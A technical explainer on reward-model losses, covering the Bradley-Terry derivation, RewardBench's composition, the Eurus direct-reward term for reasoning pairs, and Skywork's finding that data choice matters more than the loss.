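# Bradley-Terry and other training objectives for reward models: hard reasoning against general chat

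## What a reward model learns from pairs of answers

A reward model gives an answer to a prompt a single score, meant to measure how good the answer is. Developers of language models use these scores in post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, because nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness or tone. Reward models are usually trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer labeled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". The usual training objective, or loss, is Bradley-Terry, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. Researchers disagree about whether training on this difference is enough for mathematics and code, where one slip can separate a correct answer from a wrong one. Some add a term to the loss, reweight it or replace it. Others find that such changes reduce accuracy on ordinary chat, or that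 the data matter more than the loss.

The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model towards higher scores. In the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) likens the reward model to the environment in classical reinforcement learning, except that developers have to train it on people's preferences. Best-of-N sampling is a simpler use that leaves the language model unchanged. It draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

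Developers build a reward model by taking a trained language model and replacing its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next word, with a linear layer that has a single output. If $h$ is the vector of internal activations at the end of the answer, the score is $r = w^\top h + b$, where $w$ and $b$ are learned along with the rest of the network. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in this way. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt supplied 6 to 36 pairs.

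### From taste tests to a loss

The loss is based on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) traces Bradley's interest to sensory testing. Tasters have no natural scale for flavour and tire when given many samples, but they can say which of two they prefer. Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same model in 1929 for chess players.

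Each item $i$ has a positive latent strength $\pi_i$, which Bradley calls its worth, and the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is its share of the combined strength:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

Bradley gives the example of a taste test of four versions of a product. The fitted strength is 0.108 for the first version and 0.519 for the second, which gives the second an 83% chance of beating the first, or about 116 expected wins in 140 trials. The tasters preferred it 112 times. Multiplying every strength by ten would not change the probabilities, so Bradley sets the scale by the convention that the strengths add up to one.

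A neural network's output can be negative, so reward modelling works with the logarithm of the strength. Writing $\pi_i = e^{r_i}$ and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$, the logistic function or sigmoid, is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

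Bradley's tasters compared the same four products hundreds of times, so he could estimate a strength for each. This does not work for answers to prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public chatbot ranking that had 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, an answer is typically compared only once, with one other answer, and the developer also wants scores for answers that have never been compared. Instead of estimating a separate strength for each answer, developers therefore use a reward model, a function $r_\theta(x, y)$ of the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ that has the same weights $\theta$ for every answer.

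The last step is maximum likelihood: choose the weights that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. If the comparisons are independent, their joint probability is a product. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. With $r_c$ and $r_r$ for the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, each pair contributes

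$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r) = \log\left(1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss. The quantity inside it, $\Delta = r_c - r_r$, is the reward margin.

Sun and colleagues explain that the derivation assumes that every answer has a fixed true value, that each annotator perceives that value with some personal bias, and that the difference between an annotator's biases on the two answers follows a logistic distribution. The model also assumes that the answers have one consistent ordering. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give rock-paper-scissors as the standard counterexample, since no set of scores can reproduce preferences that run in a circle.

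### Only the margin counts

Suppose a reward model gives the chosen answer a score of 2 and the rejected answer a score of 1. The margin is 1 and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-1}) = 0.313$. Scores of 102 and 101, or −1 and −2, give the same loss because the margin is still 1. Both answers in a pair normally share a prompt, so the amount added to the scores can differ between prompts. Adding 100 to the score of every answer about algebra and subtracting 5 from the score of every answer about cooking doesn't change the training loss. The bias $b$ in the final linear layer cancels out of every margin, so it gets no gradient from the loss.

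Neither zero nor any other score therefore has a fixed meaning in a reward model trained this way. A correct answer to one problem and a wrong answer to another may both score 3. OpenAI partly addressed this before the reinforcement-learning stage by shifting all scores so that answers written by its labellers averaged zero, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. But a single shift for the whole model cannot align the score levels of different prompts. The developers of the Eurus reasoning models try to fix the level during training by adding the direct-reward term to the loss on reasoning pairs.

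Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't affect best-of-N, because the N answers share a prompt and stay in the same order. Sun and colleagues argue more generally that a reward model used to pick the better answer only needs to preserve the ranking, so any increasing transformation of the true reward works.

The gradient of the loss with respect to each score determines how hard a training pair pushes:

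$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_c} = -(1 - \sigma(\Delta)), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_r} = 1 - \sigma(\Delta).$$

The gradients of the loss with respect to the chosen and rejected scores are equal in size and opposite in sign, so gradient descent pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down without directly changing their average. The size of the push is $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the margin between the scores. This is the probability that the reward model still assigns to the wrong outcome. As the margin grows, both the probability and the push approach zero, because a model that already gives the right outcome a 99% chance can increase its likelihood very little.

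| Margin $\Delta$ | Predicted chance that the chosen answer wins | Loss | Size of gradient on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, calls this an implicit form of hard-example mining and says that gradients are largest for pairs with similar scores. That is true only among pairs the model already ranks correctly. The gradient with respect to the score margin has a magnitude of 0.5 when the scores are equal and nearly 1 when a pair is badly misranked. At the level of scores, then, the loss does favour the pairs that a reward model gets wrong. The update to the network's weights is also scaled by how sensitive the margin is to those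 weights, and Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Distance Distracts* that this shrinks the updates from pairs of near-identical answers.

### Preference and correctness

The same loss applies to every pair, but some labels record which of two acceptable answers a reader prefers, while others record which answer is correct. Lambert illustrates the first kind with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o. Both are acceptable, and readers will differ over which is better. He contrasts this with the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer.

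In chat, "chosen" means only that an answer was better than the other one in its pair. When a labeller ranks five answers, the third-best is chosen in two pairs and rejected in two others. That answer isn't good or bad on its own, so a loss that depends only on differences between scores suits such data well. The labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

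In mathematics or code, the label usually applies to a single answer. A program passes or fails its tests regardless of how it compares with another program. Developers can still form pairs by matching a correct answer with an incorrect one. Lambert notes that a model trained on these pairs with the pairwise loss is still a Bradley-Terry model, although parts of the literature have called it an outcome reward model. He reserves that name for a model trained on single answers labeled correct or incorrect. Pairing discards some of the information in these labels, because each pair records only that one answer is better than the other, and nothing in the loss makes correct answers to different problems score alike.

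The two kinds of label also imply different ideal margins. Let $q$ be the share of judges who prefer the first of two answers. The expected loss is

$$-q \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1 - q)\log(1 - \sigma(\Delta)),$$

and it reaches its minimum where $\sigma(\Delta) = q$. If three judges in four prefer the first answer, the best margin is $\log 3$, about 1.1, and a larger one makes the expected loss worse. Disagreement among judges thus gives a chat pair a natural stopping point. A checked mathematical answer has none: $q$ is 1, and the loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, however wide the margin becomes. The personal biases in the Bradley-Terry derivation have no obvious counterpart when a test suite supplies the label.

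Reasoning pairs also tend to be difficult because the two answers can be so similar in their text. Xie and colleagues give the example of two coding answers that look almost the same, though one contains a logical error that makes it useless. Many such pairs are hard pairs, meaning that the reward model ranks them wrongly or gives the two answers nearly equal scores. A safety pair in which one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies is far easier to tell apart. Chat also has hard pairs, for instance when a fluent answer addresses a slightly different question from the one in the prompt.

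### RewardBench

Most comparisons of losses report results on *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a set of 2,985 test pairs from the Allen Institute for AI and its collaborators. The pairs are divided into four splits and come partly from existing evaluation sets.

| Split | Pairs | Where the pairs come from | What separates the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | AlpacaEval (290), MT-Bench (68) | Usually a strong model's answer against a clearly weaker one |
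| Chat-Hard | 456 | LLMBar (419), MT-Bench (37) | Similar quality on the surface; the rejected answer often misses the instruction |
| Safety | 740 | XSTest (404), refusal sets (200), Do-Not-Answer (136) | Refusing harmful requests, and answering harmless ones that merely sound harmful |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | HumanEvalPack code (984), PRM800K mathematics (447) | Correct code against buggy code; a reference solution against a model's wrong one |

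On RewardBench, the reward model scores the two answers separately and wins the pair if the chosen answer gets the higher score. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs won, and random guessing earns 50%. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged, just as it leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. Lambert and colleagues found that very few public reward models had scores centred on zero, and that this had no bearing on their accuracy. A loss that ties scores to an absolute level can therefore raise RewardBench accuracy only if it also improves the ordering within pairs.

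Within Chat, Chat-Hard and Safety, every pair counts equally. The Reasoning score is instead the mean of the mathematics and code accuracies, which stops the more numerous code pairs from dominating. The overall score is the plain average of the four splits. ArmoRM, the leading model in the 2024 paper, scored 96.9 on Chat, 76.8 on Chat-Hard, 92.2 on Safety and 97.3 on Reasoning, for an average of 90.8. The paper reports 89.0 for ArmoRM because it included at half weight a fifth group, Prior Sets, which holds about 17,000 pairs from older preference data. In *Separate Scores*, a thread on the leaderboard's discussion page, Haoxiang-Wang objected that models without results on the older sets gained an unfair advantage, and the maintainers replied that the group was now off by default.

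The splits differ in size but count equally toward the overall score, so one Chat pair moves that score about five and a half times as far as one code pair. This matters when developers choose between losses. Chat is also the easiest split. Most of the twenty best open models in the 2024 paper scored above 90% on it, while accuracy on Reasoning across all the models tested ranged from 35% to 97%, so a new loss has far more room to show a gain on Reasoning than on Chat.

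The splits also differ in ways unrelated to quality. The leaderboard's documentation on Hugging Face lists average text lengths, which include the prompt. In the easiest AlpacaEval group, the chosen text averages 2,283 characters and the rejected text 646, so a reward model that simply preferred longer text would get many of those pairs right. In the largest LLMBar group, the rejected text is longer, averaging 712 characters against 287 for the chosen text. The two texts in the Python pairs average 618 and 616 characters, and Lambert and colleagues report that many code pairs differ by only one or two tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. In the mathematics pairs, people wrote the chosen solutions and language models wrote the rejected ones, so a reward model might get some pairs right by recognising the style rather than the error.

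Harder successors to RewardBench include RM-Bench, RMB, Preference Proxy Evaluations and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 test items, most of them built on previously unreleased prompts from real users, and leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original. In every group of items except Ties, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, which lowers the chance level to 25%. Ties uses questions with several valid answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does better on Ties if the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among its scores for the right ones, so this group tests the size of margins as well as their sign.

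The original RewardBench leaderboard is now frozen and carries a warning that many of its top models had trained on data contaminated with test material. The models also differ in size and training data, so their rankings are weak evidence about which loss works better. Experiments that change only the loss and keep the base model and data fixed are more informative. Many of them report results on the four original splits, so RewardBench remains the common benchmark.

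## The case for fixing the absolute reward on reasoning pairs

Scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model have no fixed zero. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) argues that on reasoning pairs they should have one, with correct answers above it and wrong answers below. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025) extended the argument for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It came from an unexpected result in training Eurus, a family of open language models for mathematics, code and logic, which the team then applied to their reward model, Eurus-RM-7B.

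### A surprise with DPO

The team first taught a model with 7 billion parameters, built on Mistral-7B, to imitate correct solutions. They then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, trying three methods in separate runs. None of the methods needs a separate reward model. Each uses an implicit reward that comes from the language model's own probabilities:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

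Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage, and $\beta$ is a constant, 0.1 in these runs. The reward starts at zero and becomes positive if training has made the answer more likely, or negative if less likely.

- DPO, the method of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), puts the implicit rewards of the two answers into the Bradley-Terry loss, so only the margin counts.
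- KTO does without pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, label each answer good or bad and push its reward above or below a reference point, an estimate of how far the whole model has drifted from the frozen copy.
- NCA, which Chen, He and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, trains the model to tell whether a single answer came from the frozen copy or from an ideally improved model. On a pair, its loss is $-\log\sigma(r_c) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-r_c) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-r_r)$, which ties each reward to zero.

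The team repeated the comparison on a model built on Llama-3-8B. The scores below are averages over twelve tests of code, mathematics, logic and instruction following.

| Training | 7B model: average score | 7B model: final chosen reward | Llama-3 8B model: average score | Llama-3 8B model: final chosen reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pairs | 46.5 | 0 | 46.6 | 0 |
| DPO | 44.5 | −1.26 | 42.4 | −2.7 |
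| KTO | 48.8 | 0.40 | 49.4 | 1.07 |
| NCA | 48.1 | 0.16 | 49.6 | 0.33 |

KTO and NCA improved the 7B model, while DPO made it worse on eight of the twelve tests. The DPO model's score fell most on LeetCode contest problems, from 20.0 to 8.3. Yuan and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper that a DPO run on a 70B model failed because the rewards fell towards minus infinity.

All three methods widened the margin between chosen and rejected answers. Under KTO and NCA, the chosen reward rose and the rejected reward fell. Under DPO, both fell, but the rejected reward fell faster. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a chosen reward of −1.26 means that the log-probability of a chosen answer dropped by 12.6 on average, making the answer about 300,000 times less likely. Over a 500-token answer, that is a drop of only 2.5% per token, but it affects the answers that the training data marked as better.

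Yuan and colleagues trace this to the Bradley-Terry loss inside DPO, which depends on the difference between rewards, not their level. They see no harm in that for conversation, where preference is relative and many answers to a prompt can be valid. They argue that in reasoning, correct answers occupy a much smaller space than incorrect ones, so training has to explicitly raise the reward of the correct answer rather than only widen the margin. They don't explain the mechanism, but one plausible reading is that a language model's probabilities over all possible answers must add up to one, so probability taken from one wrong answer has to go to other answers. If correct solutions are rare, much of it may go to other wrong answers. The correct answer can also lose probability while the loss improves, as long as the margin grows.

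### A correlation across three methods

The hypothesis rests on a correlation across three methods. On the 7B model, final chosen reward and average score both rank KTO first, then NCA, then DPO. With only three methods, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. On the Llama-3 model they differ, because NCA slightly outscores KTO with less than a third of KTO's chosen reward. The two methods' rewards are not directly comparable anyway. Setting the derivative of NCA's loss to zero gives an ideal chosen reward of $\log 2$, about 0.69, so NCA holds the reward down in a way that KTO does not. On both models, DPO scored lowest and was the only method with a negative chosen reward. The training mixture also held more chat pairs (340,000) than reasoning pairs (220,000), and the published curves do not show the two separately.

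DPO's failure also depended on the data. The reasoning pairs came from attempts that ran over several turns. When the team broke these into single-turn pairs and retrained the Llama-3 model, DPO scored 47.1, above the starting point of 46.6. A second version of the dataset, which the team generated with open models, raised the starting point to 49.5, and DPO lowered the score only to 49.1. With both versions combined, DPO scored 51.0, compared with 50.6 for the starting model and 50.8 for NCA. The first version of the paper stated that DPO hurt performance on most benchmarks, while the introduction to the ICLR version says that DPO sometimes hurts performance.

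Training settings may also explain part of the gap. The team used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for all three methods. Ethayarajh and colleagues give this as the default for DPO on models of about this size, but find that KTO usually works best at a rate two to ten times higher. They also warn that too high a rate lowers the implicit rewards of both good and bad answers, and both fell in the DPO runs.

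Further evidence shows that DPO can damage reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained on the same reasoning dataset and found that DPO cut the average score of a larger model, Mixtral-8×7B, from 56.3 to 50.1 over eight tests, while NCA raised it to 57.9. A 7B model improved from 24.5 to 25.5 with DPO and to 35.7 with NCA. They also explain the results by the contrast between relative and absolute rewards, but the two papers are not fully independent because they share two authors and the data. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) offers more independent support from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where plain DPO lowered the log-probability of correct solutions. Adding a term that rewards the likelihood of the chosen solution stopped the fall, and accuracy was 73.1% with the term and much lower without it.

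Chosen rewards also fall outside reasoning tasks, though. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports the effect in models trained on a single prompt with one-token answers such as "Yes" and "Never". The probability of the preferred token fell by at least 0.21 in every run, and when the two answers had similar meanings, the probability often moved to tokens that meant the opposite. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also identifies similarity between the chosen and rejected answers as an important cause. Reasoning pairs are often very similar, so similarity could explain DPO's trouble with them whether or not correct answers are rare.

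### The objective

The Eurus team then applied the lesson to their reward model. For pairs from UltraInteract, their reasoning dataset, the loss is

$$L = \underbrace{-\log\sigma(r_c - r_r)}_{\text{Bradley-Terry}} \; \underbrace{-\log\sigma(r_c) - \log\sigma(-r_r)}_{\text{direct-reward term } L_{DR}}.$$

The direct-reward term is a pointwise cross-entropy loss, which trains the model to classify each answer as correct or incorrect, with a reward of zero as the boundary. It has the same weight as the Bradley-Terry term. On all other pairs the team used the Bradley-Terry loss alone, in line with their view that the absolute reward matters little in conversation.

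Suppose the correct answer scores 3 and the wrong one 2. Bradley-Terry pushes the correct score up by 0.27 and the wrong score down by the same amount. The direct-reward term pushes the correct score up by only 0.05, because it is already well above zero, and pushes the wrong score down by 0.88. The combined pushes are 0.32 up and 1.15 down, so the average of the two scores falls as well. The same arithmetic for other pairs gives:

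| Scores $(r_c, r_r)$ | Bradley-Terry push on each score | Direct-reward push up on $r_c$ | Direct-reward push down on $r_r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| (−2, −3) | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| (2.5, −2.5) | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The first three pairs have the same margin, so their Bradley-Terry loss is the same, while the direct-reward term corrects whichever score is on the wrong side of zero. In the last pair, both scores are on the right side and five points apart. The Bradley-Terry gradient is almost zero there, and the direct-reward gradient is about eleven times as large. The direct-reward term therefore encourages wider margins as well as fixing the absolute level of the scores, and the Eurus experiments do not separate the two effects.

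The argument for the term also does not carry over directly from language models to reward models, so using it in a reward model needs separate evidence. A language model's implicit reward is tied to a probability, so when the reward for a correct answer falls, the model writes that answer less often. A reward model's scores do not have to sum to a fixed total, so lowering the score of a correct answer does not make a wrong answer more likely.

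### UltraInteract

That evidence came from UltraInteract, a dataset of about 86,000 instructions and 220,000 pairs built from twelve existing datasets. About 113,000 of the pairs cover mathematics, 97,000 coding and 10,000 logic. The team chose problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to solve, and used almost only datasets with known solutions. The labels record whether an answer matches the known solution or passes the tests, so no person or model had to judge which answer was better. One coding dataset had neither solutions nor tests, and the team left it out of the pairs.

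Each instruction is the root of a "preference tree". A language model splits the problem into steps and writes out its reasoning or a Python program. An interpreter runs the code to check the answer, and GPT-4, which is given the reference answer, writes a critique. After a wrong attempt, the model tries again using the result and the critique, until it answers correctly or reaches the limit of five turns. Every turn can provide a pair of one correct and one incorrect attempt.

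Correct attempts were hard to get for some problems. The team sampled 20 attempts at a time, moved from cheaper models up to GPT-4 Turbo when none succeeded, and finally gave the model the reference solution. For mathematics without code, they masked the numbers in that solution so the model could not copy the answer. They also threw out programs that failed a syntax check, since a reward model could learn to spot broken syntax and ignore the reasoning.

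Writing style may have remained as another shortcut. The correct attempts came largely from GPT models, while the incorrect ones came from four open models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-Coder-33B. A reward model could separate some of these pairs by style, and a loss that gives each answer its own target would then attach a positive or negative score to that style.

For the reward model, the team added 240,000 single-turn pairs by matching correct attempts with wrong attempts from other turns of the same tree. They mixed in 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset rated by GPT-4, and 3,000 from UltraSafety. The direct-reward term applied to the remaining pairs, about 57% of the roughly 800,000 total. The team started from the 7B language model already trained on correct solutions and trained it for one pass over the pairs. OpenBMB, the group that publishes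 the Eurus models, released the reward model with open weights.

### What the term did to the reward model

Yuan and colleagues plotted the chosen and rejected scores during training under each loss. With Bradley-Terry alone, the margin between them widened, but the chosen score moved unsteadily and the rejected score stayed above zero most of the time. With the direct-reward term alone, the margin also widened, and chosen scores settled above zero and rejected scores below it. Using both terms gave curves much like those from the direct-reward term alone.

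The paper presents these curves as a sign that the absolute level matters in reward-model training. They do confirm that the term has its intended effect. But under Bradley-Terry a positive score for a wrong answer is not an error, because zero has no meaning there. The chosen score also rose over training with or without the term, so the fall that prompted the idea in DPO did not occur in the reward model. A fixed boundary also does not keep scores within a narrow range. In the example on OpenBMB's model card, two answers to a question about the word "sural" differ by 47.4 points.

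Accuracy is better evidence. Adding the direct-reward term raised the score on RewardBench's Reasoning split from 77.5 to 87.0. The team also tested best-of-N on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2's answers to HumanEval and MBPP, which are sets of short programming tasks, and MATH, which consists of competition problems. The accuracies below are for the reward model choosing among 16 answers.

| Choice among 16 answers | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH |
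|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 39.6 | 30.1 | 40.2 | 8.5 |
| Majority vote | 40.9 | 37.1 | 52.8 | 16.8 |
| Starling-RM-34B, a larger reward model | 45.7 | 40.4 | 56.5 | 7.7 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 47.0 | 43.9 | 57.3 | 17.3 |
| Eurus-RM-7B without the direct-reward term | 50.0 | 42.1 | 56.3 | 16.9 |
| Eurus-RM-7B without the Bradley-Terry term | 48.2 | 40.1 | 57.8 | 17.1 |
| A correct answer is among the 16 | 92.7 | 58.6 | 80.4 | 35.5 |

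Eurus-RM-7B beat a reward model almost five times its size on all four tests, but the direct-reward term contributed little to that. The term raised accuracy by 1.8 points on MBPP, 1.0 on GSM8K and 0.4 on MATH, and lowered it by 3.0 on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. Average accuracy over the four tests was 41.4 with the term and 41.3 without it. At smaller values of N, too, the term never lowered accuracy on MBPP, GSM8K or MATH, and its benefit tended to grow with N. Still, differences of this size may be partly noise, since removing the 3,000 UltraSafety pairs, less than half a percent of the data, changed the HumanEval and GSM8K results by more than removing the term did.

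The gain is 9.5 points on RewardBench but almost zero in best-of-16, possibly because the two involve different kinds of pairs. Many of RewardBench's code pairs differ by only a token or two, whereas sixteen sampled answers usually differ in many ways.

The ICLR version adds a test with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a solution in steps and concentrates on promising partial solutions. The reward model guided Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on samples of 500 problems. Accuracy rose from 25.8% to 46.6% on GSM8K (the paper's text gives 46.8%) and from 6.4% to 9.2% on MATH. With Starling-RM-7B as the guide, accuracy was 44.8% on GSM8K and 6.6% on MATH. The test did not include a version of the reward model trained without the direct-reward term, so it does not separate that term's effect from the effects of the training data and the rest of the model.

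These scores are all out of date. Later in 2024, *AceMath* (2024) reported 96.7% on GSM8K and 85.5% on MATH500, a subset of MATH, for a 7B reward model choosing among eight answers, though the answers came from much stronger language models. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes RewardBench as nearly saturated.

### Pointwise cross-entropy after Eurus

In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024), several members of the Eurus team, including its first author, later compared DPO, KTO, NCA and pointwise cross-entropy as losses for reward models that score mathematical solutions through the implicit reward. They trained the models on 33,000 mathematics problems from UltraInteract, with eight solutions to each, and tested them by best-of-N on MATH. All four losses produced strong reward models. Cross-entropy needed less data than DPO and did best when the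 team combined the scores with majority voting, which favours the Eurus term.

KTO, however, gave the weakest reward model of the four, though it was the only method whose training improved the underlying model's own answers. In the Eurus runs, which trained models to write solutions, KTO had performed best on the 7B model and DPO worst. That ranking had suggested the direct-reward term, but it did not hold when the methods were used to train reward models.

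Lin and Han (2026) later revived the original argument about language models in *Surgical Post-Training*. They argue that relative ranking is unsuitable for reasoning because a model can lower the DPO loss by making the wrong answer less likely without making the right one more likely. They have a stronger model correct a language model's failed solutions with as few edits as possible. They then train the language model on the resulting pairs, applying the same formula as the direct-reward term to implicit rewards. With 4,000 such pairs, the full method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B by 6.2% on average. Their main results use a variant that subtracts a running average of the rewards from both scores before applying the loss. Correct and incorrect answers keep separate targets, but the boundary between them moves with the data instead of staying at zero.

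## The case for the plain Bradley-Terry loss

The Eurus team handled hard reasoning pairs by adding a term to the loss. Skywork AI, a research group at the Chinese company Kunlun, instead concluded that developers should keep the Bradley-Terry loss and improve the training pairs. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained one model on the same pairs with eight different losses. No alternative beat Bradley-Terry on RewardBench's overall score, whereas choosing better pairs raised that score by almost six points.

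### Eight losses on one dataset

The base model was Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, and the dataset held about 80,000 pairs. Of the eight losses, only pointwise cross-entropy gives each answer its own target. The other seven depend on the reward margin $\Delta = r_c - r_r$ alone and differ in how hard they push on it. They include Bradley-Terry itself and two versions of focal loss, which gives hard pairs more weight. The remaining four are:

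- Hinge loss, $\max(0, m - \Delta)$, pushes with constant strength until the margin reaches a target $m$, then stops.
- Margin mean squared error (margin MSE), $(\Delta - m)^2$, pulls every margin towards exactly $m$, and so narrows any that are already wider.
- Tempered log, $\frac{1 - \sigma(\Delta)^{1-t}}{1-t}$ with $t$ negative, replaces the logarithm with a function that has a floor. A badly misranked pair then adds only a limited loss and has almost no gradient.
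- Temperature-adjusted Bradley-Terry, $-\log\sigma(\Delta/T)$, divides the margin by a constant $T$. If $T$ is above 1, the model needs a wider margin to reach the same confidence.

Liu and colleagues do not give their values for $m$, $t$ and $T$. With the example values $m = 2$, $t = -1$ and $T = 2$, the losses push on the margin as follows, where a negative number means that the loss narrows it.

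| Margin $\Delta$ | Bradley-Terry | Hinge | Margin MSE | Tempered log | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | −2 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The RewardBench results were:

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
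| Temperature-adjusted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Margin MSE | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Pointwise cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

Bradley-Terry has the best average because of its Chat score. On Reasoning, six of the seven alternatives beat it by 0.1 to 0.6 points. Focal loss and the temperature variant scored slightly higher than Bradley-Terry on Chat-Hard and Reasoning but 1.5 points lower on Chat, a difference of only five or six pairs. Margin MSE had the best Reasoning score, beating Bradley-Terry by 0.6 points, or about five mathematics pairs or twelve code pairs. However, it got 20 more Chat pairs wrong than Bradley-Terry did.

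The temperature variant gives a rough idea of how much of this is noise. A reward model can cancel the temperature by multiplying all its scores by $T$, which leaves every ranking unchanged, so the two losses have the same best solution. They differ only in how training proceeds. For instance, a higher temperature weakens the gradients. Even so, the two models scored 1.5 points apart on Chat and 0.7 apart on Safety. The paper gives a single figure for each loss, without error bars, and gaps of this size between the other losses could have the same cause. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer Bradley-Terry to focal loss, and no reason to switch to focal loss.

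Two results are too large to dismiss in this way. Tempered log had the best Chat score but lost four points, about 18 pairs, on Chat-Hard. That fits the shape of the loss, which nearly ignores the pairs that the model gets most wrong. Pointwise cross-entropy got about 75 more Chat pairs wrong than Bradley-Terry. It also had the lowest score of the eight on Reasoning, where we would expect a gain if the Eurus argument were right.

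However, this does not directly test the Eurus loss, which adds cross-entropy to Bradley-Terry and was applied only to reasoning pairs. Skywork used Bradley-Terry alone on every pair, including chat. The labels also differ. More than a third of Skywork's pairs are about mathematics, but in nearly all of those, an earlier reward model, ArmoRM, chose which answer to label as better, and nobody checked either answer against a solution. The chosen answer may be wrong, or both may be right, so the Eurus argument hardly applies to these pairs.

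### Choosing the pairs

Liu and colleagues then kept the Bradley-Terry loss and varied the data. They compared their 80,000 selected pairs with the 378,000 from which they had selected them, and with a mixture of 700,000 that another team had assembled from eight sources, including the Eurus team's UltraInteract and UltraFeedback. The results for Gemma-2-27B were:

| Training pairs | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
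|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 88.1 | 97.5 | 71.7 | 90.0 | 93.4 |
| 378,000 | 92.6 | 94.4 | 87.5 | 91.9 | 96.7 |
| 80,000 | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |

An 8B Llama model gave the same order, with averages of 86.9, 91.8 and 92.5. Excluding cross-entropy, the choice of loss changed the average by at most 1.5 points, while the choice of data changed it by 5.7. Most of that 5.7-point difference came from using different sources. Cutting the data from 378,000 pairs to 80,000 added only 1.2 points for Gemma and 0.7 for Llama, and slightly lowered Reasoning for both. Some training prompts overlapped with RewardBench's, though this was also true of the 700,000-pair mixture.

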